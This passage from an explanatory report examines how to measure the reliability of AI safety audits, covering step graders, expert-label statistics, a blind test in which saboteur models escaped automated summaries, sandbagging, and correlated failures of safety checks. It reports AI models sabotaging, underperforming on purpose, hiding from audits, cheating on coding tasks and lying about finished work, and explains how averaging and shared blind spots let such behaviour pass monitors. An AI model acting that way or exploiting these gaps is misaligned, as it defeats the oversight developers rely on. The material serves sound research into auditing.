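Zhang and colleagues also found that existing graders' scores kept rising while accuracy fell, though their own grader had less of this problem. Training against a grader doesn't always fail. In experiments by Gan and colleagues, a model's average accuracy was 59.2% before training and 59.0% after training with a conventional step grader. Ordinary training on final answers raised it to 63.0%, and adding their own grader raised it to 65.4%. They used the step scores only for problems on which every attempt had failed, so the model had less opportunity to exploit them.

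These researchers could detect the failures because they knew the correct answers. With real targets, an auditor's accuracy could fall unnoticed while its step grades improve. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of training methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. They add that models and their evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

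For this reason, a developer should keep some graders out of training. Suppose that during training, the share of steps that pass the training grader rises from 70% to 95%, but the share that pass a held-out grader rises only from 70% to 73%. Most of the apparent improvement is probably specific to the training grader. The held-out check shouldn't rely only on another language model, which may reward the same careful-sounding prose. The developer also shouldn't repeatedly select the version of the auditor that scores best on the held-out check, because this gradually turns the check into a training signal.

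None of the studies in this section tests a process reward model on safety-audit logs. Enough outcome labels exist for a first attempt with TIPS, since the 11,648 AuditBench audits are more than three times the number of examples TIPS needed in mathematics. But the audits cover only 14 planted behaviours, so a grader might predict outcomes by learning which behaviours auditors usually find, without checking any steps. A fair test would use different behaviours for training and testing, and compare the grader's step labels with those of human experts.

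## How much can a few expert labels establish?

A step grader will make mistakes, whether the developer trains one or uses a general-purpose model, and the developer needs expert labels to find out how many. Experts have time to label only a small share of the steps. Statistical methods can combine their labels with the grader's judgements on many more steps, but the gain depends on how good the grader is and how the developer chose the steps for experts to label.

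Suppose a grader has judged 1,000 steps from a set of audit logs and flagged 12% of them. Experts then label another 100 steps, drawn at random from the same logs, and the grader judges those too.

| | Faulty, according to experts | Sound, according to experts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 86 | 89 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The developer wants to know what share of all steps in these logs is faulty. The expert labels alone give an estimate of 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 16%. The 1,000 machine judgements are useful only if they improve on that estimate.

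### Correcting for the grader's errors

The flag rate includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. If the developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes both errors:

fault rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, this gives 0.07/0.65, or about 10.8%. In a set of 1,000 steps with 108 faulty ones, this grader would flag about 75 of the faulty steps and 45 of the sound ones, 120 in total. The raw rate of 12% was nearly right only because the 45 false alarms roughly offset the 32 misses.

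In practice, the developer has to estimate both error rates from the labels. Only 10 of the labelled steps are faulty, and catching 7 of them is consistent with a sensitivity from 35% to 93%. If specificity stays at 95%, the corrected fault rate then ranges from 23% down to 8%. Specificity is estimated from the other 90 steps and has a narrower interval, from 89% to 99%, but this uncertainty matters at least as much because most steps are sound. If sensitivity stays at 70%, the corrected fault rate ranges from about 2% to 16% across that interval.

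The correction can produce impossible values. If the flag rate were 4% and the developer still assumed a specificity of 95%, the estimated fault rate would be −1.5%. Negative rates also appeared in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

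Comparing two rates is even harder. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled rows per condition to correct the difference between two experimental conditions. The interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so the labels couldn't establish which condition had the higher rate. A developer who compares two auditors using 48 labelled steps for each will probably have a similar problem.

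### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the grader's average and adds the mean difference between expert and grader labels on the labelled sample. It doesn't use the grader's error rates. In the example, experts found 10 faulty steps among the 100 and the grader flagged 11, a difference of −1 percentage point, so the estimate is 12% − 1% = 11%.

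The method works even with a badly biased grader, because the random sample lets us estimate the grader's net bias. Its precision depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree about individual steps. Here they disagree on seven steps, and the interval is barely narrower than the one from expert labels alone.

A tuned version gives the grader a weight, *λ*:

fault rate = expert rate + *λ* × (flag rate on the 1,000 steps − flag rate on the labelled 100).

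A weight of 0 leaves the grader out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a well-chosen weight never makes it less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.54.

| Method | Estimated fault rate | Approximate 95% interval | Equivalent number of expert labels |
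| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert labels alone | 10.0% | 4.1–15.9% | 100 |
| Correction for error rates | 11.5% | 3.3–19.7% | 51 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 11.0% | 5.4–16.6% | 112 |
| Tuned version | 10.5% | 5.8–15.3% | 155 |

The correction gives 11.5% here, not 10.8%, because the specificity in the labelled sample is 86/90, slightly above 95%. With so few labels, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the labels alone. The tuned method makes 100 labels as informative as about 155 without the grader, but having the grader judge millions more steps would raise that only to about 165. A better grader, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would help much more and could make 100 labels as informative as up to about 500.

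*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the correction. The paper also tests the methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, using human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals for the share of comparisons that one chatbot won were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with tuned prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction. The 41 to 49 human labels in each test would give intervals roughly 25 points wide on their own, so using the machine judges apparently didn't reduce the number of human labels needed. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46.

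The correction can also give better estimates than expert labels alone, but only if the grader is accurate enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. By their formula, if 10% of steps are faulty, the grader needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 93% each, even with unlimited machine judgements. None of the seven judges they examined on chatbot preferences met the conditions.

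### When the logs change

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled steps are a random sample of the steps the developer wants to know about. Suppose a new auditor makes faulty steps 30% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The grader would flag about 24% of the steps. Adding the old difference of −1 point gives 23%, which is far too low, but the correction gives 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason.

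That advantage disappears if the new auditor's faults are harder to spot. If the grader catches only 40% of them, it flags about 15% of the steps, and the corrected estimate is 16% when 30% of the steps are actually faulty. This is a realistic worry because the physics graders flagged wrong answers far more readily than errors behind correct answers. A developer should label a fresh random sample whenever the auditor, the grader or the kind of target changes.

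### When experts find no faults

Suppose experts label 30 random steps and find no faults. If 9.5% of all steps were faulty, a sample this size would still contain no faults 5% of the time, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is therefore about 9.5%. When no faults are found, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of labelled steps. To get it below 1%, experts would have to label 299 random steps without finding a fault.

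The same calculation applies to the 880 steps that the grader left unflagged in the example. If experts checked 30 of them and found no faults, the 880 could still contain up to about 84 missed faults, more than the number of real faults among the 120 flagged steps. The bound also assumes that experts recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 70%, the bound rises from 9.5% to 13.6%.

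### Steps from the same audit

All the intervals so far assume that steps are independent. In real logs, an auditor that misunderstands a tool's output early on may misread it many times, so 50 steps from one audit contain less information than 50 steps from 50 audits. For audits of equal length, the effective number of independent steps is

total steps / (1 + (steps per audit − 1) × correlation).

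The correlation measures how much the labels within an audit resemble each other. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every step in an audit has the same label. With 10 audits of 50 steps and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of labels is 500/5.9, or about 85. If the experts find that 10% of the steps are faulty, the margin of error is about 6.4 percentage points, instead of the 2.6 it would be if the labels were unrelated.

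Labelling more steps in the same audits hardly helps. With this correlation, an audit can't be worth more than 10 independent steps, so the 10 audits can't be worth more than 100, however long they are. Spreading the 500 labels over 50 audits would make them worth about 263 independent steps. This takes extra time because experts have to understand each new audit before they can judge its steps, but it is usually a better use of the labels.

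Another way to handle clustering is to resample whole groups of data and measure how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. It calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling 82 whole papers instead of the 65,704 pairs, redrawing the model's sensitivity and specificity each time. A developer could resample whole audits, or whole targets if several audits share a target.

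### Where to spend expert time

To estimate a fault rate, experts should label a random sample. To find faults, they should read flagged steps or steps on which two graders disagree. In the example, 64% of flagged steps are faulty, compared with 10% of all steps, so experts would find faults about six times as fast by reading only flagged steps as by reading a random sample.

A developer who uses only those flagged steps to estimate the overall fault rate would underestimate it. Multiplying the 12% flag rate by 64% gives 7.6%, which leaves out every fault the grader missed. The labelled sample suggests that 3 in 89 unflagged steps are faulty, or about 30 of the 880. The grader's sensitivity would also appear to be 100%, because every fault the experts found would already be flagged.

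A developer can pursue both aims by fixing the size of each sample beforehand and weighting the results. Suppose experts label 50 flagged steps, of which 32 are faulty, and 50 unflagged steps, of which 2 are faulty. The estimated overall rate is

0.12 × 64% + 0.88 × 4% = 11.2%.

One more faulty step in the unflagged sample would raise this estimate by about 1.8 points, but one more in the flagged sample would raise it by only 0.24. To estimate the rate precisely, most of the labels should therefore go to unflagged steps, about 73 in every 100 in this example. The experts shouldn't simply choose the next step based on what they have just found. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions allow plans that do.

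Unflagged steps that led to correct verdicts are worth sampling separately at random, because neither the grader nor the verdict indicates a fault in them. In audits with planted behaviours, the developer can identify these steps. If there are 500 such steps and experts find 2 faults in a sample of 60, the estimate is about 17 missed faults in total, with an interval from 2 to 58.

A random sample may still contain too few faulty steps to measure sensitivity well. Under Lee and colleagues' allocation rule for the error-rate correction, the labelled set in this example would have roughly three sound steps for every faulty one, compared with nine in the random sample. Planted faults can supply the additional faulty steps, but graders may catch them more easily than natural ones.

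### Limiting one kind of mistake

Sometimes one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers AI-written solutions to hard mathematical problems, where valid solutions are rare and experts can't read every attempt. Its verifier should discard as many invalid solutions as possible while discarding at most, say, 5% of the valid ones.

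If *p* is the share of solutions that are valid, the number that experts have to read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − share of invalid solutions discarded) / (*p* × share of valid solutions kept).

Suppose 10% of solutions are valid and the verifier keeps 95% of them. Experts then read about 6.9 solutions for each valid one if the verifier discards 38% of the invalid ones, and about 3.8 if it discards 70%.

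Those percentages are close to what the researchers found on one benchmark. The lower figure came from asking a model 16 times whether a whole solution was valid and counting its votes. The higher figure came from their own method, in which a model proposes specific errors in different parts of the solution and then judges each proposed error 16 times. It discards the solution if enough votes confirm that any one error is serious. Across their experiments, the method reduced the number of invalid solutions that experts had to read by 46% on average, or 57% after they trained the model that judges the errors.

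The researchers chose the thresholds for these results on the same solutions they used for testing, so the results carry no guarantee. In a separate test, they set the threshold on 100 other valid solutions. The threshold could discard at most one of the 100 if they wanted 90% confidence that it would wrongly discard no more than 5% of valid solutions. On new problems, the verifier then wrongly discarded 2 of 50 valid solutions and correctly discarded 45 of 58 invalid ones. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so this test alone can't confirm the 5% limit. The valid solutions were all official and the invalid ones were all written by models, so differences in style may also have made them easier to tell apart.

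A developer looking for faulty audit steps would instead limit the share of faulty steps that the grader clears, while sparing experts from reviewing as many sound steps as possible. To establish with 90% confidence that the grader clears at most 5% of faulty steps, the developer would need at least 45 known faulty steps, and with only 45 the grader would have to flag them all. A grader that misses 5% of faulty steps would flag all 45 with probability 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. If 10% of steps are faulty, experts would need to label about 450 random steps to find 45 faulty ones. The guarantee would cover only faults like those 45.

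### Comparing machine graders with people

A developer who can't afford experts might consider graders with less training. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a way to choose between these graders and a machine. Both grade the same items, and the researchers measure how far each grade is from the expert grade, as a share of the scoring scale. A regression then estimates the average difference between machine and human errors, allowing for differences between individual graders.

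In a small pilot, three administrative assistants graded 141 school essays between them, and three research assistants each graded 48 answers about biology. GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' error of about 16%, a statistically significant difference. Its error on the biology answers was 1.5 points lower, which was not significant. Grading 47 essays cost $0.19 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with one administrative assistant.

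The biology result doesn't show that the machine and the non-experts were equally good. The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 points. When they did not allow for differences between graders, they estimated a statistically significant advantage of 5.3 points, so the conclusion depended heavily on whether the analysis allowed for those differences.

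The report also compares ways of instructing the machine. On HarmBench, a test of whether models carry out harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with a single rubric and 23.5% when the researchers split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. More detailed instructions may therefore make a step grader worse, so a developer should test them on expert-labelled steps first. These comparisons need expert grades, and Dev and colleagues note that their cost estimates assume such grades already exist.

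### Errors that no formula repairs

All these methods treat the expert labels as correct. Suppose 14% of steps are faulty, but experts label only 10% of steps as faulty because neither they nor the grader detect certain missing controls. With more labels, every estimate in the table above would approach 10% and its interval would narrow, so the developer would become more confident in an estimate that is too low.

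Expert labels can be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined 42 solutions that mathematics experts had labelled as valid and found that five were invalid. One of the five wrongly assumed that every cut inside a rectangle runs all the way across it. People also often disagree about which step is faulty, so even a careful label may reflect one person's reading.

Showing experts the grader's verdict makes shared errors more likely. In the study of recommended products, the labelling form displayed the machine judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases labels towards it. The judge will then seem more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small. Experts should label steps before they see the grader's flags, and at least two should label some of the same steps independently.

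Independent labelling doesn't help if the experts have the same training and overlook the same things. A developer can look for these shared blind spots by asking someone from another field to review a few audits, or by planting a fault that the experts are likely to miss. If the experts miss it, the developer has found a blind spot but still doesn't know how often faults of that kind occur naturally.

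## How do sound steps get lost on the way to the verdict?

Even if every step in an audit is sound, someone still has to combine thousands of results into one verdict. Evidence can disappear at that stage, as it did in a blind test that Anthropic published in January 2026.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess new models, so a model with the goal of undermining the company would have many opportunities. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the company's pre-release audit would catch such a model if it did nothing to hide.

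They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. They told it to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its responses to real internal requests, and trained copies on those responses with the instruction and the private reasoning removed. Two of the three saboteurs were trained on responses from a model told to be subtle, although some of those responses were blatant. One of these two was also given invented documents that supplied a motive. The third saboteur was trained on responses from a model told to do as much damage as possible. The two benign models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents about how Claude should behave.

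Each model then went through a production-style audit. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, scored them on several dimensions and wrote an overall summary. One of the researchers, Sam Bowman, had two hours to classify all five models. He does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

He classified all five models correctly. In his note on the saboteurs, he gave a ">97% chance that they're trying to sabotage us", and he put each benign model below 50%. Someone guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew that three were saboteurs. The result is encouraging, but three catches out of three are compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 5%).

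The automated auditor alone surfaced only one saboteur, the one trained to do as much damage as possible.

### Where the evidence went

The auditor had already found the evidence against the other two. In one transcript, a saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged this kind of behaviour. But the overall summary left it out, and these two saboteurs' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by opening the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

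A step grader that checked only the transcript scores would have rated this audit highly. The fault was in the report, which omitted important results.

An average can hide sabotage. Suppose a model commits sabotage in ten of 2,100 transcripts, and those ten score 9 out of 10 instead of 2. The mean rises by 10 × 7/2,100, or about 0.03. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two models' means has a standard error of about 0.06, so a rise of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The model would need to commit sabotage in about 37 transcripts before the difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

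### Means, maxima and counts

Other ways of combining the scores would preserve more of the evidence, but each produces its own false alarms. The table compares four invented models with 2,100 transcripts each. Ordinary transcripts score 2, odd but harmless ones score 6, and sabotage scores 9. The two erratic models each have 200 odd but harmless transcripts. The judge mistakenly gives a 9 to one transcript from the steady benign model and two from the erratic benign model.

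| Invented model | Mean | Maximum | Average of the top 20 | Transcripts scoring 8 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady, benign | 2.00 | 9 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Erratic, benign | 2.39 | 9 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Steady, 10 acts of sabotage | 2.03 | 9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Erratic, 10 acts of sabotage | 2.41 | 9 | 7.5 | 10 |

Both the mean and the average of the top 20 make the erratic benign model look worse than the steady saboteur. The maximum is the same for all four. It will usually be high in an audit of this size, because a judge that wrongly gives a 9 to one harmless transcript in 1,000 has about an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 2,100 transcripts.

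Counting the transcripts above a threshold works best here, but only because the judge makes few mistakes. If the judge wrongly gave high scores to 0.5% of harmless transcripts, a benign model would have ten or eleven high scores, so a count of ten would not be evidence that a model is unsafe. The developer therefore needs to know the usual count for benign models. A count also treats all high scores alike, although one transcript in which the model states that it intends to commit sabotage may be more informative than ten strange ones.

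For that reason, someone has to read the top-scoring transcripts. At three minutes each, two hours is enough to read 40. A random 40 of one saboteur's 2,100 transcripts would have only about a 17% chance of including any of the ten acts of sabotage, whereas the top 40 would include all ten if the judge had scored them correctly.

This can also cause false alarms, because the seed instructions are adversarial and any model's worst transcripts may look bad. In one transcript, the benign starting model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for more examples of clear sabotage but couldn't substantiate any, so he kept his estimate below 50%. In a real audit, he would have followed this up. Reading a known benign model's top transcripts alongside the target's would help a reviewer judge how unusual such a case is.

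A program could also check whether the overall summary mentions every transcript that scored 8 or more. This would catch transcripts that the summary left out entirely, but not ones it misinterpreted.

### How far the test carries over

The saboteurs were easy to catch because their training did not teach them to hide, and they also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. The auditor learned the intentions of some of them by writing the first words of their replies or reading their private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues note that this may work only on models trained in these artificial ways, though Bowman also found sabotage in the actions of all three. A saboteur that recognised the audit and behaved well during it could have escaped detection.

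The benign models, however, made the test harder because they were more erratic than the models Anthropic releases, so the two subtler saboteurs did not stand out in the averages. Treutlein and colleagues write that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But both benign models also scored significantly worse than the released model, so a rule that flagged every model with a worse average would probably have flagged all five.

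Reading the worst transcripts can also miss a careful saboteur. Suppose a model solves 74% of research tasks when it could solve 80%, and every failure looks like an honest mistake. No single transcript is evidence of sabotage, so the only evidence is the lower success rate. An auditor would need about 770 tasks for each of two models to detect a gap of this size 80% of the time, and would also need to know that the model could solve 80%. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditors do this kind of investigation effectively. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the human auditors could not reliably tell models that underperformed on purpose from benign ones. Tests of the models' outputs failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model well.

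### When correct evidence produces too much confidence

In Anthropic's test, the summary left out evidence of a flaw. Aggregation can also go wrong when nothing is left out, if several reassuring results are less independent than they look. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this argument about AI systems that research the safety of their successors.

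In one thought experiment, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Together they make scheming very unlikely if they are independent, but they can all mislead at once if they rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

As with two graders reading the same log, a second check helps less if it tends to miss the same cases as the first. If each check misses 10% of flawed models, the share that gets past both is

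1% + 9% × correlation between the misses,

which is 1% if the misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if both checks miss the same models.

With ten papers, the difference is much larger. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. Each paper would reassure the developer about every honest model and about half of all scheming ones. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that their shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The probability is then about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher. More papers based on the same theory could never bring it below 2.4%.

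Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of correlation. AI agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share assumptions and methods. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others may be unknown. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out will be wrong at the same time.

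A developer could rely on only a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. The developer could also draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conclusions depend on which assumptions, with probabilities attached. The diagram shows the known links but leaves out any nobody has noticed.

### What supports the argument

The arithmetic is sound, but Bowkis and colleagues give no measured example of a real safety assessment that was overconfident for this reason. Their evidence about current models is about errors in single pieces of work. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished a task in 29% of samples. Such errors matter, but they could occur without any mistake in aggregation.

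*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily be more independent.

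This also affects graders. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Forecasting gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

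These correlations don't prove that the models share a defect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement was expected, and that two unrelated models often fail together just because some questions are hard. The same can happen with audits. Suppose 10% of flaws are hard to find, and two unrelated checks each miss 91% of those and 1% of the rest. Each check misses 10% of all flaws, but about 8.3% of all flaws get past both.

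Those flaws go undetected whether the cause is shared training or shared difficulty, but the remedy depends on which it is. If the cause is shared training, a grader from another company may help. If any grader that reads transcripts would struggle to find the flaws, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test of the model's internal activity.

### The reply that people will discount the evidence

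The best reply to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, is a reader's comment on the paper's LessWrong summary. The commenter argues that people rarely trust delegated work as much as their own. They know that AI-generated research contains errors, even if they can't tell where, so it will change their beliefs less. Millions of AI-generated papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones would. Weak evidence and slow progress would then be bigger problems than overconfidence.

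This is a plausible description of a careful reader, and it weakens the prediction that developers will end up badly overconfident. But the developer has to discount the whole body of research for the assumptions it shares, because enough papers will overcome a discount applied to each one separately. In the example with ten papers, suppose the developer distrusts each paper and assumes that it would reassure them about 80% of scheming models instead of 50%. Ten papers then give a probability of scheming of about 2.6%, which happens to be nearly right. With 30 papers, the same discount gives 0.03%, while the correct figure is still about 2.4%.

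Carlsmith is optimistic for a different reason. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues answer that science often corrects its mistakes through later experiments, while a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices. That reply is strongest for severe, hidden flaws, since developers do learn from mistakes about ordinary flaws, such as sycophancy, after release.

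Anthropic has published an essay that proposes "largely-independent lines of defense", including interpretability audits, behavioural red-teaming and monitoring soon after release. These use different kinds of evidence, so they should fail together less often than three graders reading the same transcripts. A developer can test whether they are largely independent by planting flaws and comparing which ones each check misses. Suppose two checks each miss 4 of 40 planted flaws. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss the same 0.4 flaws on average. They would both miss three or more of the same flaws by chance in only about one in 630 tests, so that result would be strong evidence of a common weakness.

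Such a measurement may not hold for a new kind of model. Another commenter on the LessWrong summary compares this to the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Analysts estimated the correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen, and their pricing models failed together when prices fell. Similarly, two checks that miss different planted flaws could both fail to catch a model that has learned to recognise audits.

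### When agents agree because they copy each other

A developer might instead let several auditors discuss a case until they agree. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied six systems in which AI agents play medical specialists, discuss a multiple-choice question and settle on an answer. All the agents in each system ran on the same model. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the discussions in 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure.

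In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents relied on this description without going back to the image, and they all agreed on a wrong answer.

In 98.42% of cases, agents at least once repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. Repeating a correct view does no harm in itself. More worryingly, the final answer overrode a correct minority in 5.11% of cases. In one of these, an agent correctly saw that the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged, but the system followed two others that had read them as normal.

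In 28.76% of cases, the system treated an agent's role as a reason to believe that agent. In about 5.48%, possibly including some of the same cases, agents supported the same answer with incompatible arguments. In one case, three specialists chose the same option using contradictory rules for staging cancer, and the agent that summarised the discussion described this as a difference in terminology.

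Human experts confirmed 152 of 200 sampled flags, so about a quarter may be false alarms. The rate at which systems overrode a correct minority rose from about 4% in the first round to 17–19% in later rounds, but only unresolved cases, which were probably harder, reached those rounds. Majorities also overrule minorities that are wrong, so the 5.11% doesn't show that following the majority is a bad rule overall. Still, the discussions didn't reliably improve accuracy, and many systems did worse than a single agent when that agent was strong.

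The study shows that agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that anyone has checked the answer. A second auditor, like a second grader, should therefore reach its own conclusion before any discussion. Zhu and colleagues also describe a useful review, in which the reviewing agent gave a reason the others could check. It pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two failures of a medical procedure.

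Majority rule suits safety audits even less than medical questions, because one auditor that finds a flaw can be right when nine others find nothing. If ten runs of Anthropic's investigator were independent, at least one would find the hidden goal about 75% of the time, but a majority would find it less than 0.1% of the time. However, following up every report means investigating false alarms too. If each run also had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a clean model, ten runs would raise at least one about 40% of the time, and someone would have to try to reproduce each reported flaw.
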